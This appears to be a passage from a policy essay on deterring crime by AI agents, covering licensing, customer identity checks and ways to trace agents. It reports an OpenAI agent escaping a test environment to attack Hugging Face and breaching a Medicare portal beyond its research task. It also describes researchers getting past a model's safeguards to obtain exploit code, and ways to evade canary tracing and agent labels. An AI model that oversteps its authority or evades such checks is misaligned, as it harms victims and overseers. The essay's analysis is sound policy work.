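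A harder objection is that an agent is a general-purpose tool. The agent that collected the contact details of Kendall's relatives could collect the same details for sending wedding invitations, and an official deciding in advance whether to allow it can't know which job it will get. Approval makes more sense for a particular job, such as running a prison or moving customers' money, because the official can then test the agent on the relevant laws. This fits the priority that O'Keefe and colleagues give to government agents. For private developers, they discuss a system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, in which a company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a product, but they warn that strictly limiting who may possess powerful agents could create other risks.

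They also suggest several rules that are weaker than requiring approval. A law could require developers to assess the risk of their agents breaking the law and to set out precautions. Courts could let people cancel a contract that an AI henchman had induced them to sign. That would protect someone an agent had cheated in a business deal, but not Kendall, whose extortionists never meant to enforce anything in court. For official decisions, Congress could go further and void any action by a government AI agent that had not first passed a test of law-following. An official who wanted a decision to stand would then have a reason to use an approved agent, even without inspections.

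Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, focuses on agents that are already running. It would require the largest developers to report incidents, preserve forensic records and be able to shut their systems down, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. A shutdown could have cut short a long series of extortions. It would help a single victim with 24 hours to pay only if somebody reported the threat quickly and the developer could tell which agent had sent it.

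### Licensing agents that refuse

A licence can require agents to refuse illegal orders, for example by setting a minimum score on the law-following test that O'Keefe and colleagues propose. A legislature could therefore have both refusal by the agents and outside control, since the licensing authority would decide which agents companies could offer.

This would answer part of Shah's objection that a principal can replace an agent that refuses. If every agent on the market had to refuse, the principal would gain little by switching. In the earlier example, 20 attempts gave a gang about a 64 percent chance of finding an agent that complied. If a licence raised each agent's chance of refusing from 95 to 99.9 percent, the gang's chance would fall to about 2 percent. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent. But a trick that works on one agent may work on all of them, in which case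 trying 20 agents would give the gang the same chance as trying one.

Verifying such a high standard would take a lot of testing. An agent that complies with one illegal order in 1,000 will usually pass a test of 100. A regulator could be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000 only if the agent refused about 3,000 test orders in a row. Those orders would also have to resemble what criminals ask for, and the agent would have to behave the same way when it suspected a test. Surprise inspections after release could make tests harder to recognise, because inspectors could send illegal orders through ordinary customer accounts.

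Developers also change their models often, so a licence for last month's version is weak evidence about this month's. Testing every small update in full would be slow, but if no update needed a new test, a developer could win approval with a cautious model and then make it less cautious. The FRONTIER Act would leave its regulator to define which modifications are substantial. A licence that required refusal would need a similar rule for changes made by deployers, since a company that rents an approved agent may be able to give it new instructions or tools.

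A licence would not take an obedient agent away from a gang that already had one. A licensing authority can restrict which agents companies sell, but it can't recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. The licence would do more to stop impulsive offenders, who use whatever agent is easiest to get.

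## What do identity checks on customers catch?

A gang that rents its AI agent from a company has to open an account, which gives the company a chance to ask who they are. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are good at finding people and businesses already on a list, such as a sanctions list. They also leave a name on file for the police. They are much worse at spotting someone who plans a crime, such as extorting a teenager, but has a genuine passport and no criminal record.

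### What happens in a check

Banks developed know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and AI companies have copied parts of them. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a check that developers may have to pass before using some of the company's models. The developer photographs an original government identity document and, if asked, takes a selfie. An applicant whose face doesn't match the document fails, which makes a stolen passport less useful. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which stops someone from using one passport to open many accounts.

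OpenAI asks a business for its legal name and address, and may also ask for its registration number and for proof that the applicant can act for it. It may compare the answers with official business or tax records. Banks are also supposed to identify the beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls the business. Otherwise a gang could hide behind a shell company, which does no real business but can still hold a bank account. OpenAI's list of what applicants should have ready doesn't include the beneficial owner, though reviewers can ask for more information.

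Sanctions screening compares the applicant's name with government lists of people and companies it is illegal to deal with. OpenAI had introduced this screening by April 2025 with help from Persona, an identity verification company, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*.

The provider can then put the customer in a risk tier. A bank should ask a florist fewer questions than it asks a shell company that moves money for a foreign politician. Similarly, an AI company can reserve its riskiest models for customers who have passed more checks. The provider also has to keep monitoring customers after admitting them, since a gang could buy a respectable company that has already passed the checks.

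Apart from this monitoring, a KYC check mostly compares applicants with existing records. If Kendall's extortionists had no convictions and used their own passports, they would probably pass. But a check can also deter criminals it wouldn't recognise, because they would have to put their real names on file. In the earlier example, extorting Kendall stopped being worthwhile once the chance of capture reached 9 percent, and a gang whose real names were on file could easily face a higher chance than that.

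### Who has to show identification?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks every customer for an identity document. OpenAI's best-known identity-check scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began on 5 February 2026 and is for people who do computer security work. Defenders and attackers often need the same help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone who wants to repair them or exploit them. Since the request doesn't reveal the purpose, OpenAI also considers who is asking.

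In April OpenAI announced it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. At the time, Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user's request for working attack code for a published security flaw. It wrote the code for an approved user but declined to aim it at a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialists, built the live attack and tried it on a test service.

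OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red.

| Access | Who can get it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Models with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified adults and approved organisations | Fewer refusals of security work on some models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on newer models, and specialised models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber |

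OpenAI warns businesses that signing a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Approved customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell their access. The most sensitive model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval and accepts requests only from internet addresses on an agreed list.

Individual members also have to protect their accounts with a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential that stays on a small physical device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check connects a real person to the account, and the passkey protects the account at each login. The article gives 1 September 2026 as the starting date, but OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October. Members who drop the protection can lose their access and have to verify their identity again. Organisations follow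 a separate process.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that customers may face when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine platform checks. Persona runs this check too. The customer needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, which usually takes less than five minutes in total. Anthropic can still ban a customer who has passed, for example for repeatedly breaking its rules or for opening the account in an unsupported country.

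These schemes would probably not have caught Kendall's extortionists. They had no use for a model that writes attack code, so they would have had no reason to apply for Daybreak. Anthropic's routine checks might have covered them, but Anthropic doesn't publish exactly what triggers a check. An ordinary account would have been enough if the model had been willing to help.

### Checks by computing providers

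A gang can avoid the AI companies by renting computers and running an open-weight model on them. The company that rents out the computers could then check the gang's identity instead. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that the US government require such checks. "Compute" means the processing power and infrastructure needed to train and run AI models.

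The scheme would apply to customers who use more than a set amount of computation. Providers already bill customers by the hour for each chip, and they could convert those hours into a total number of calculations. They would have to identify customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold as training methods improved.

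Egan and Heim see an advantage in identity checks over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't take back an exported chip. They also foresee AI systems renting their own computers, for instance to copy themselves, and want providers to make sure that each customer is a legitimate legal entity.

The scheme is meant for companies that train the most advanced models, and Egan and Heim exclude the computing used to run finished models. Writing threats to one teenager takes a tiny amount of computation compared with training such a model. A threshold low enough to cover the gang would also cover a great many small businesses and students.

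American law has not gone even this far. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal rested on a January 2021 executive order and partly on President Biden's now-repealed 2023 order on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from an identity-checking company, still described the final rule as yet to come in 2026.

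The Commerce Department has moved faster on hardware. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* describes a rule on advanced chips that includes a know-your-customer (KYC) vetting form. But a manufacturer that knows who ordered the chips doesn't necessarily know who will later rent time on them.

A rule for foreign customers also assumes that a provider can tell who is foreign. In June 2026 the government gave Anthropic an order that depended on this, and Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign.

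### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

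The government learned of their report and invoked its export control powers. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect at once, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

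Wider use of Anthropic's identity check would have solved only part of the problem. The check accepts driving licences, which usually don't show nationality. Many people also use Claude through another company's software, so Anthropic could know which company held the account without knowing who was using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a legal analysis, points out that an American firm could break such an order if a foreign employee used an internal tool or an autonomous agent that relied on the model.

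On 26 June the government let more than 100 American organisations, including companies and federal agencies, use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet these conditions or if circumstances changed. None of the reported conditions required Anthropic to check nationality. Anthropic's immediate remedy was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than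 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

The shutdown probably prevented very little crime. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. The company had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. Nationality is also a poor guide to criminal intent, and an American gang would have kept its access if Anthropic had been able to carry out the order as written.

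### What happened when researchers tested KYC

Banks and company-formation agents have worked under KYC rules for decades, and their discouraging record gives some idea of what AI companies can expect.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on firms that set up companies for clients. In 2010 and 2011 the researchers posed as consultants from various countries and emailed nearly 3,800 of these firms, most of them twice. They requested a shell company and asked which identity documents they would have to provide. International rules require firms to find out who really owns such a company. Of the firms that replied, 22 percent asked for no identification.

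The researchers also calculated that a customer would have to approach 11 firms, on average, to get an offer of an untraceable company. The average was more than 25 in offshore financial centres, which have the worst reputation, and about 10 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Most American firms ignored the emails, but over 40 percent of those that answered required no identification.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their rules, and the average was 10 approaches. The two samples differed, so this doesn't prove that compliance got worse, but it shows little sign of improvement. Rules did seem to make some difference. In the first round, the strictness of a country's rules accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in how well its firms complied.

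Firms also did little to distinguish risky customers from safe ones. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) found that firms replied less often to customers who seemed to pose a corruption risk, but were less likely to comply with the rules as well. Offering to pay extra also reduced compliance. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) describes a later experiment in which the researchers used shell companies to ask banks around the world for accounts. The banks treated companies that showed signs of corruption or terrorist financing almost the same as those that looked innocuous. The amount of money on offer made little difference, so greed doesn't explain the result very well. The researchers suggest that bank staff were following routines.

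David Lewis, executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, said in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had a "100% failure rate". He also complained that checks too often became a matter of ticking boxes. It is hard to measure how much criminal money the checks intercept, because launderers work in secret.

AI companies could do better. The shell-company researchers recorded what firms said they would require, and a firm that sounded lax in an email might have been stricter before completing a sale. Software that compares a selfie with a passport doesn't skip the comparison because a customer offers to pay extra. A customer who wants one of the best models can choose from only a few companies, compared with thousands of firms that set up companies.

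An AI company that accepts business customers is exposed to some of the weaknesses of company registration. If a gang can buy an untraceable company after ten emails, it can apply for an account in that company's name, and official records may not expose the gang. When Findley, Gullo and colleagues wrote, the British company register did not ask owners for proof of identity, and one entry named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

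### Bought, stolen and borrowed identities

AI companies have already dealt with customers who open false accounts on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models to copy its abilities. Anthropic did not offer Claude commercially in China.

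The companies got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any account Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a single account might not have looked unusual. Anthropic identified the companies from technical traces such as internet addresses and information attached to the requests.

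Anthropic doesn't report how many of these accounts had passed a photo check, so the case is better evidence about ordinary sign-up than about checks of passports and selfies. The fraudsters most often used accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which were the easiest to get. Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three.

Stricter checks would make such a network more expensive. Suppose a usable false identity costs $100 and can verify only one account. A network of 20,000 accounts would then need $2 million worth of identities, plus replacements whenever Anthropic banned accounts. Kendall's extortionists needed only one account for a crime that brought in $90,000, so an extra $100 would hardly deter them. Identity checks should therefore do more to stop schemes that need thousands of accounts than to stop a single extortion.

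How hard it is to use a false identity depends on which kind the check can detect. A live selfie makes a stolen document harder to use, but it doesn't help if the document's owner takes the selfie and then lets somebody else use the account. A hardware passkey protects an honest member's account from being hijacked. *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passkeys, argues that a passkey also makes compromised accounts much harder to resell. But a member who sells an account can hand over the device with it.

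Honest businesses have stronger reasons to guard their access. OpenAI requires approved organisations to cover its losses if someone uses their credentials in breach of the agreement and a third party makes a claim. A shell company with no assets could sign the same agreement without worrying about having to pay.

### Most people a check flags may be innocent

A check that classifies most people correctly can still be wrong about most of those it flags, because criminals are rare. Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply for accounts and 1,000 of them are criminals. The check flags 70 percent of the criminals and 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 700 criminals and lets the other 300 open accounts. It also flags 9,990 people who are not criminals, so only about one in 15 flagged applicants is a criminal.

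The company could have staff review everyone the check flagged, which would take about 2,700 hours at 15 minutes each. A large AI company could afford this, but the reviewers would need information that the first check didn't have. Otherwise they would be guessing, and after a few hundred innocent applicants they might start to approve people out of habit.

The 70 percent figure may also be too high. OpenAI and Anthropic don't give detection rates when they describe these checks, and the banks in the field experiment barely distinguished risky customers from safe ones. A check that flagged criminals no more often than anyone else would stop 10 of the 1,000 and still inconvenience 9,990 innocent people.

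A much larger share of the people flagged are criminals if a company checks only those who ask for something dangerous. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a model that can write attack code, and that 500 of them are criminals because the model attracts them. The same check would flag 350 criminals and 95 others, so nearly four in five of the people flagged would be criminals. This is a good reason to put the strictest checks on a programme like Daybreak rather than on every chatbot account. But the check might wrongly flag more than 1 percent of honest applicants there, since a security researcher's application can look a lot like an attacker's.

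### Privacy and exclusion

The people who pass also give up some privacy, because a company now holds a picture of their face and passport. Anthropic says that it collects only what it needs, that it doesn't train models on the data, and that Persona keeps the images and must delete them within limits Anthropic sets. Anthropic can look at the images to decide an appeal, and it may have to disclose them in response to a valid legal demand. This makes the records useful to the police, but it could also expose a dissident whose government made such a demand.

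To limit the intrusion, Egan and Heim would have computing providers check only very large customers. They argue that providers wouldn't need to inspect anyone's work, because they already know from billing how much computing each customer uses.

Some honest people can't pass identity checks at all. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject digital identity documents and temporary paper ones, so someone who has just lost a driving licence may have to wait. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Individual members need a paid plan and a compatible security key, which may be a significant expense for a volunteer who maintains free software in a poorer country. Sobhan reports that after the June order, some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" for AI that Europeans relied on.

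OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) defends identity checks as the fairer way to limit access to a dangerous tool. The company wants clear, objective criteria so that it doesn't have to decide arbitrarily who may defend themselves. This is a reasonable argument against handpicking a few dozen organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because an unknown researcher can at least apply. People who fail OpenAI's check can also keep using the products they already had, so a mistaken rejection harms most of them much less than losing a bank account would.

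OpenAI's handling of mistakes is harder to defend. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. A technical fault in the verification process once led OpenAI to remove access from some Daybreak Blue members. The company apologised and told them to apply again, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. Anthropic lets people who have used up their attempts ask for help through a form. Staff who can overturn a result can help an honest applicant with a damaged passport, but an impostor can also try to persuade them.

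## Can an agent's actions be traced to the person behind it?

An identity check leaves a name on file, but the police can use it only if they can connect a crime to the right account. Kendall can show them a threatening email and the address of the wallet that received his coins. Neither shows which AI company, if any, ran the agent that wrote the email. Before prosecutors can charge the gang, investigators have to answer four questions.

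| Question | What could answer it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent sent the threat? | An identifier attached to the agent, or technical traces in the email | The agent poses as a human or as somebody else's agent |
| Which account ran the agent? | The AI company's records | Nobody knows which company to ask, or the gang ran the model on its own computer |
| Who controlled the account? | An identity check or payment details | The gang bought, stole or borrowed the identity |
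| What did that person order? | The instructions to the agent | The gang deleted them, or the agent turned to crime unprompted |

### Where the trail breaks

Agents are easy to copy and delete, so even finding out which one acted can be hard. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's wifi. By then the open-source agents are gone. An agent calling itself a version of Claude approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it.

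In Arbel and colleagues' terms, "thin" identity ties each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity would also tell agents apart, by grouping those that share stable goals, so that the law could penalise agents directly. Thin identity would be enough for Kendall, since the police want the gang. But anyone who risks liability for an agent has a reason to hide their connection to it, and starting another agent is far easier than stealing a passport.

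The evidence is also split between the victim and the AI company. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) that the victim sees what the agent does but not the account behind it. The AI company sees the account and whatever the agent sends to the model, but not what the agent does with the model's answers. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its tests. Nobody could attribute the attack until the two investigations were connected.

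Detectives can bridge this gap in a single case with platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues think the real problem is the number of cases, because each one needs its own investigation across several organisations. The FBI can't run one for every sextortion report it receives. The payment trail also may not lead to a person. Gong notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) that software can already control a cryptocurrency wallet and use financial services on public blockchains without any account in a human's name.

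### Labels attached in advance

Agents would be easier to trace if they carried labels before anything went wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares identity binding, which links an agent to an authenticated person or company, to car registration. If a car drives off after an accident, a pedestrian can note its number plate without learning who owns it, and the police can look up the owner. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the names of agents' owners and release one only when the law required it.

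An agent identifier would do the job of the plate. Each running copy of an agent would have its own, since two copies of the same model may have different users and behave differently. If an agent split a harmful task among several sub-agents, the identifier could connect them all to the original. Existing login tokens each work with only one service, so they wouldn't show that the same agent bought Kendall's details from a data broker and emailed him. Internet addresses can't reliably identify an agent either, since they can change and several people may share one.

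The identifier could also carry certificates, which are checkable claims about, for example, the tools an agent can use or how closely a human supervises it. A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable.

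Chan and colleagues warn that criminals could steal identifiers, and that people can strip identifying data from content. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, find that people can use fairly simple means to remove or forge the marks that companies put on AI-generated content. Cryptographic signatures make forgery much harder, but an agent can still leave the signature off.

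Kendall's extortionists would remove the label. Their agent was posing as a human, and a chat server that admits humans can't reject everyone who lacks an agent identifier. It would first have to identify which members were agents, and the puzzles usually used to tell humans from software are unreliable, according to Chan and colleagues. Labels are more useful where a service can refuse unlabelled agents, as a bank might. They should also work better on careless owners than on criminals, because careless owners don't plan to remove them.

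Arbel and colleagues propose an agent-run company, the "A-corp", which would extend labelling to whole teams of agents. A managing agent would hold the company's master key and issue limited permissions to the others. One agent might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Each agent would sign its actions with its own permission, so an investigator could trace a signature back through the chain of permissions to the company and its owner, whose name would be on a public record. The company couldn't avoid responsibility by arguing that a junior agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would treat everything done with the company's credentials as the company's own act.

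Finding the owner would not guarantee compensation. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit owners' liability to what they had invested, partly to encourage people to register. Courts could still make owners pay more in some cases, for example by disregarding the company when someone has abused the corporate form.

### Who uses agent identifiers now?

Technology companies have built some of the tools needed to trace an agent's actions. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, so a website can verify that a request came from that product. The signature doesn't name the user, but a victim can use it to find out which company to ask. Google Cloud ties each agent's credentials to the computing environment where the agent runs, so a thief can't use them elsewhere.

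Governments and standards bodies are at an earlier stage. The US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026, and a Chinese committee is drafting national standards for agents' identity codes and how to manage them. A meeting of scientists, companies and officials in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing agents, including traceable identity and auditability.

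These efforts don't yet amount to a common system. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list agent identity standards among the infrastructure that is still missing. They explain that a company can govern its own agents alone, but depends on shared rules and public systems once those agents deal with strangers' agents on the open internet. An identifier that only its issuer recognises is of little use to a victim. Many agents also exist for only a few minutes, so giving each one a lasting credential is impractical.

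### Tracing an agent that has no label

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace unregistered agents. Investigators plant a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read. If the agent uses a model on an AI company's servers, it will probably pass the signal to the model, and the company can search its records for the canary.

Suppose Kendall calls the police within an hour of the threat. An officer takes over his side of the conversation and replies that the exchange has delayed the transfer under case number KX-4471-TQ. The agent sends this reply to its model to decide what to do next. The officer then asks each AI company to look for that number in the messages its models received in the few minutes after the reply. If a company finds the number, it can identify the account running the agent, suspend it, preserve the evidence and respond to a court order for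 the customer's name.

The companies only have to search the sessions active at that moment. In the researchers' tests, the search recovered every code they had planted in conversations. Codes on web pages didn't always reach the model, because agents often strip or summarise a page first.

A gang that knew about the method could have another program reword every message before the AI company saw it, removing the case number. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tried planting traits of meaning and style, such as an angry tone or a particular way of framing a topic. In the conversation test, they drew five traits at random from a list of 30 and worked them into the messages. A classifier then searched for conversations with at least three of the five. The web and hacking tests also used five traits but required four matches.

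| Setting | Found with no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at the traits | Innocent sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking agents | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The conversation results matter most for Kendall, but they are the least robust. A gang that knew the full list of traits, but not which five the police had chosen, could rewrite its incoming messages and escape detection about four times in five. With nine planted traits instead of five, the company still found 84.7 percent of the conversations after targeted rewriting. The rewriting also made messages more than twice as long and removed over a quarter of their names and numbers, which will make an extortionist's agent worse at collecting the money if it loses track of amounts and deadlines.

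False matches are a problem even when the gang does nothing to hide. If a company had 10,000 conversations under way at the time, a test with a 1.5 percent false-match rate would flag about 150 innocent ones. A stricter test, which required six matches out of nine, had a false-match rate of 0.2 percent and would flag about 20, but it found only 79 percent of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues treat the result as a ranked list of leads for someone to review. The police could shorten the list by sending another message with different traits, since few innocent users should match twice.

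These figures come from laboratory tests, and the conversations were synthetic. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The hacking error rate is based on only 150 sessions.

The method also depends on an honest AI company that keeps records and answers requests, and it can't trace a self-hosted agent with no vendor account. The agent has to read what the police plant. If it sends a threat and waits for the money without reading replies, it won't see a canary in an officer's reply, so the police would have to guess where it was going next and plant one there in advance.

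### What an audit log has to contain

Finding the account doesn't show what its owner ordered the agent to do. To show that, a log has to contain the principal's instructions, each tool the agent used, the settings it chose and what happened as a result. It should also include any human approvals. Chan and colleagues suggest that software for supervising agents could record when a user explicitly approved an action that later harmed someone.

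No single organisation normally has all of this. The AI company has the text its model received and produced. The deployer has the record of tools and actions, and each website or bank has the requests it received. In Kendall's case the deployer is the gang, which can erase its own log, so the AI company's record would be the best evidence. But that record may not contain an obvious order to commit extortion. A gang could split the job by asking one agent to collect contact details and another to write a stern payment reminder, then use its own software to connect the two.

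A common way to detect tampering with a log is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. Somebody who controls the whole log can recalculate them all, so an outsider needs to keep a recent fingerprint for comparison. The method can detect later changes to the log, but not entries that were false from the start or actions the agent never recorded.

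An investigation may be impossible if a company has already deleted its logs. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months for systems it classes as high-risk, but that category wouldn't normally include a general-purpose agent rented by a gang. Keeping logs longer helps investigators who start late, but it also lets thieves steal more of what users told their agents.

### The Medicare portal breach

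A breach in Australia shows how slow attribution can be even when the developer is well known and nobody is trying to hide. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

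Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles a timeline from news reports and OpenAI's account. The agent found a way to make the server run its instructions through a public reporting page, without a password. OpenAI discovered this only in mid-August, about eight weeks after the breach, when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review earlier tests. It told the government almost four weeks later, on 10 September, by emailing a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's payments. Staff read the message the next day, told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 96 days after the breach.

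Different safeguards would have shortened different parts of this delay. Services Australia could have used a signed identifier on the agent's requests to work out whom to call in June, but only if staff had noticed the intrusion, and they seem to have learned of it from the email. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have avoided the first eight weeks of delay. OpenAI chose to wait the next four weeks because, it said, it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. It also said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI would have found nothing in its August review if it had deleted its June records after a month.

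Officials in Canberra also lost time, according to emails and texts reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Services Australia had been slow to report data breaches before any agent was involved. An audit covered by iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that it had reported 117 of 165 breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them. Faster tracing would do little for victims if the organisations at either end delayed reporting the result.

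OpenAI had developed the model and was also running the agent, so there was no customer to find. But the last question in the chain remained, because OpenAI had apparently ordered health research, not a break-in. Hacking offences usually require proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, so a complete trail can lead to a company that may owe compensation or a fine without leading to anyone who committed a crime. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an analysis by the law firm Sparke Helmore, considers how Australian criminal and privacy law may apply when an AI system gains access without human intervention.

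### When does tracing deter crime?

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that accountability has legal force only if an act can be reliably traced to a specific person. It notes that even perfect monitoring of an anonymous agent doesn't identify a defendant. But identifying a defendant deters crime only if the police can reach that person and prove what they ordered.

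Suppose investigators can trace 80 percent of extortions to an account, and half of those accounts lead to the real culprit. The police can arrest a quarter of these culprits, and records prove that the culprit gave the order in 80 percent of those cases. The gang's chance of punishment is then 8 percent, just below the 9 percent at which extorting Kendall stops being worthwhile. Tracing every extortion to an account would raise the chance to 10 percent, enough to deter the gang. But if the police could arrest only one culprit in ten, even tracing every extortion would leave the chance at 4 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why better tracing could matter a lot for a gang in Kendall's own country and hardly at all for one whose government protects it.

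A trace can also end at the wrong person. He and colleagues use the term "straw principal" for someone who passes an identity check on a criminal's behalf. They observe that every real-name registration system has produced a black market in verified accounts. The straw principal may lead the police to the gang. If not, the police have a defendant who may know nothing about the extortion and has no money to repay Kendall.

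Even when an agent is traced to the right person, that person can claim that a stranger hijacked it. Agents sometimes follow malicious instructions hidden in web pages, an attack known as prompt injection. A full log would often clear an honest owner, because it would include the page and show when the agent's behaviour changed. But a careful criminal could hide an illegal order in a harmless-looking page and ask their own agent to read it. The log would then look like the record of a hijacking, and the police would have to find out who controlled the page.

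Nobody has yet measured how much agent tracing deters crime. In describing one tracing system, He and colleagues say they plan to report how often Chinese authorities trace agents through it. They warn that a low number could mean either that the system deters misuse or that few people use it.

### Can tracing protect privacy?

If every agent carried its owner's name, each website it visited could learn who the owner was and what they were doing. Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity can endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. Someone might reasonably want an agent to look up a disease or an employer's misconduct anonymously.

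China's national identity system for agents is designed to hide an agent's owner from businesses while letting the authorities identify them. He et al., some of whom work for the institutions that built the system, call the method "split-knowledge binding". A user proves their identity once, with a face check run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry gives a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a separate government body that registers the user's agents under that number. The Center doesn't know who the user is and the ministry doesn't know about the agents, so tracing an agent to its owner requires the Center to look up the number and the ministry to match it to a person.

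The agent receives a credential proving that a verified person is responsible for it. Each time it uses a service that requires such proof, it presents fresh proof, and the service keeps a record. If the agent then defrauds someone, a legal authority can order the Center to hand over the reference number and order the ministry to identify the person it belongs to. A thief who copied only one agency's database couldn't link agents to people's names.

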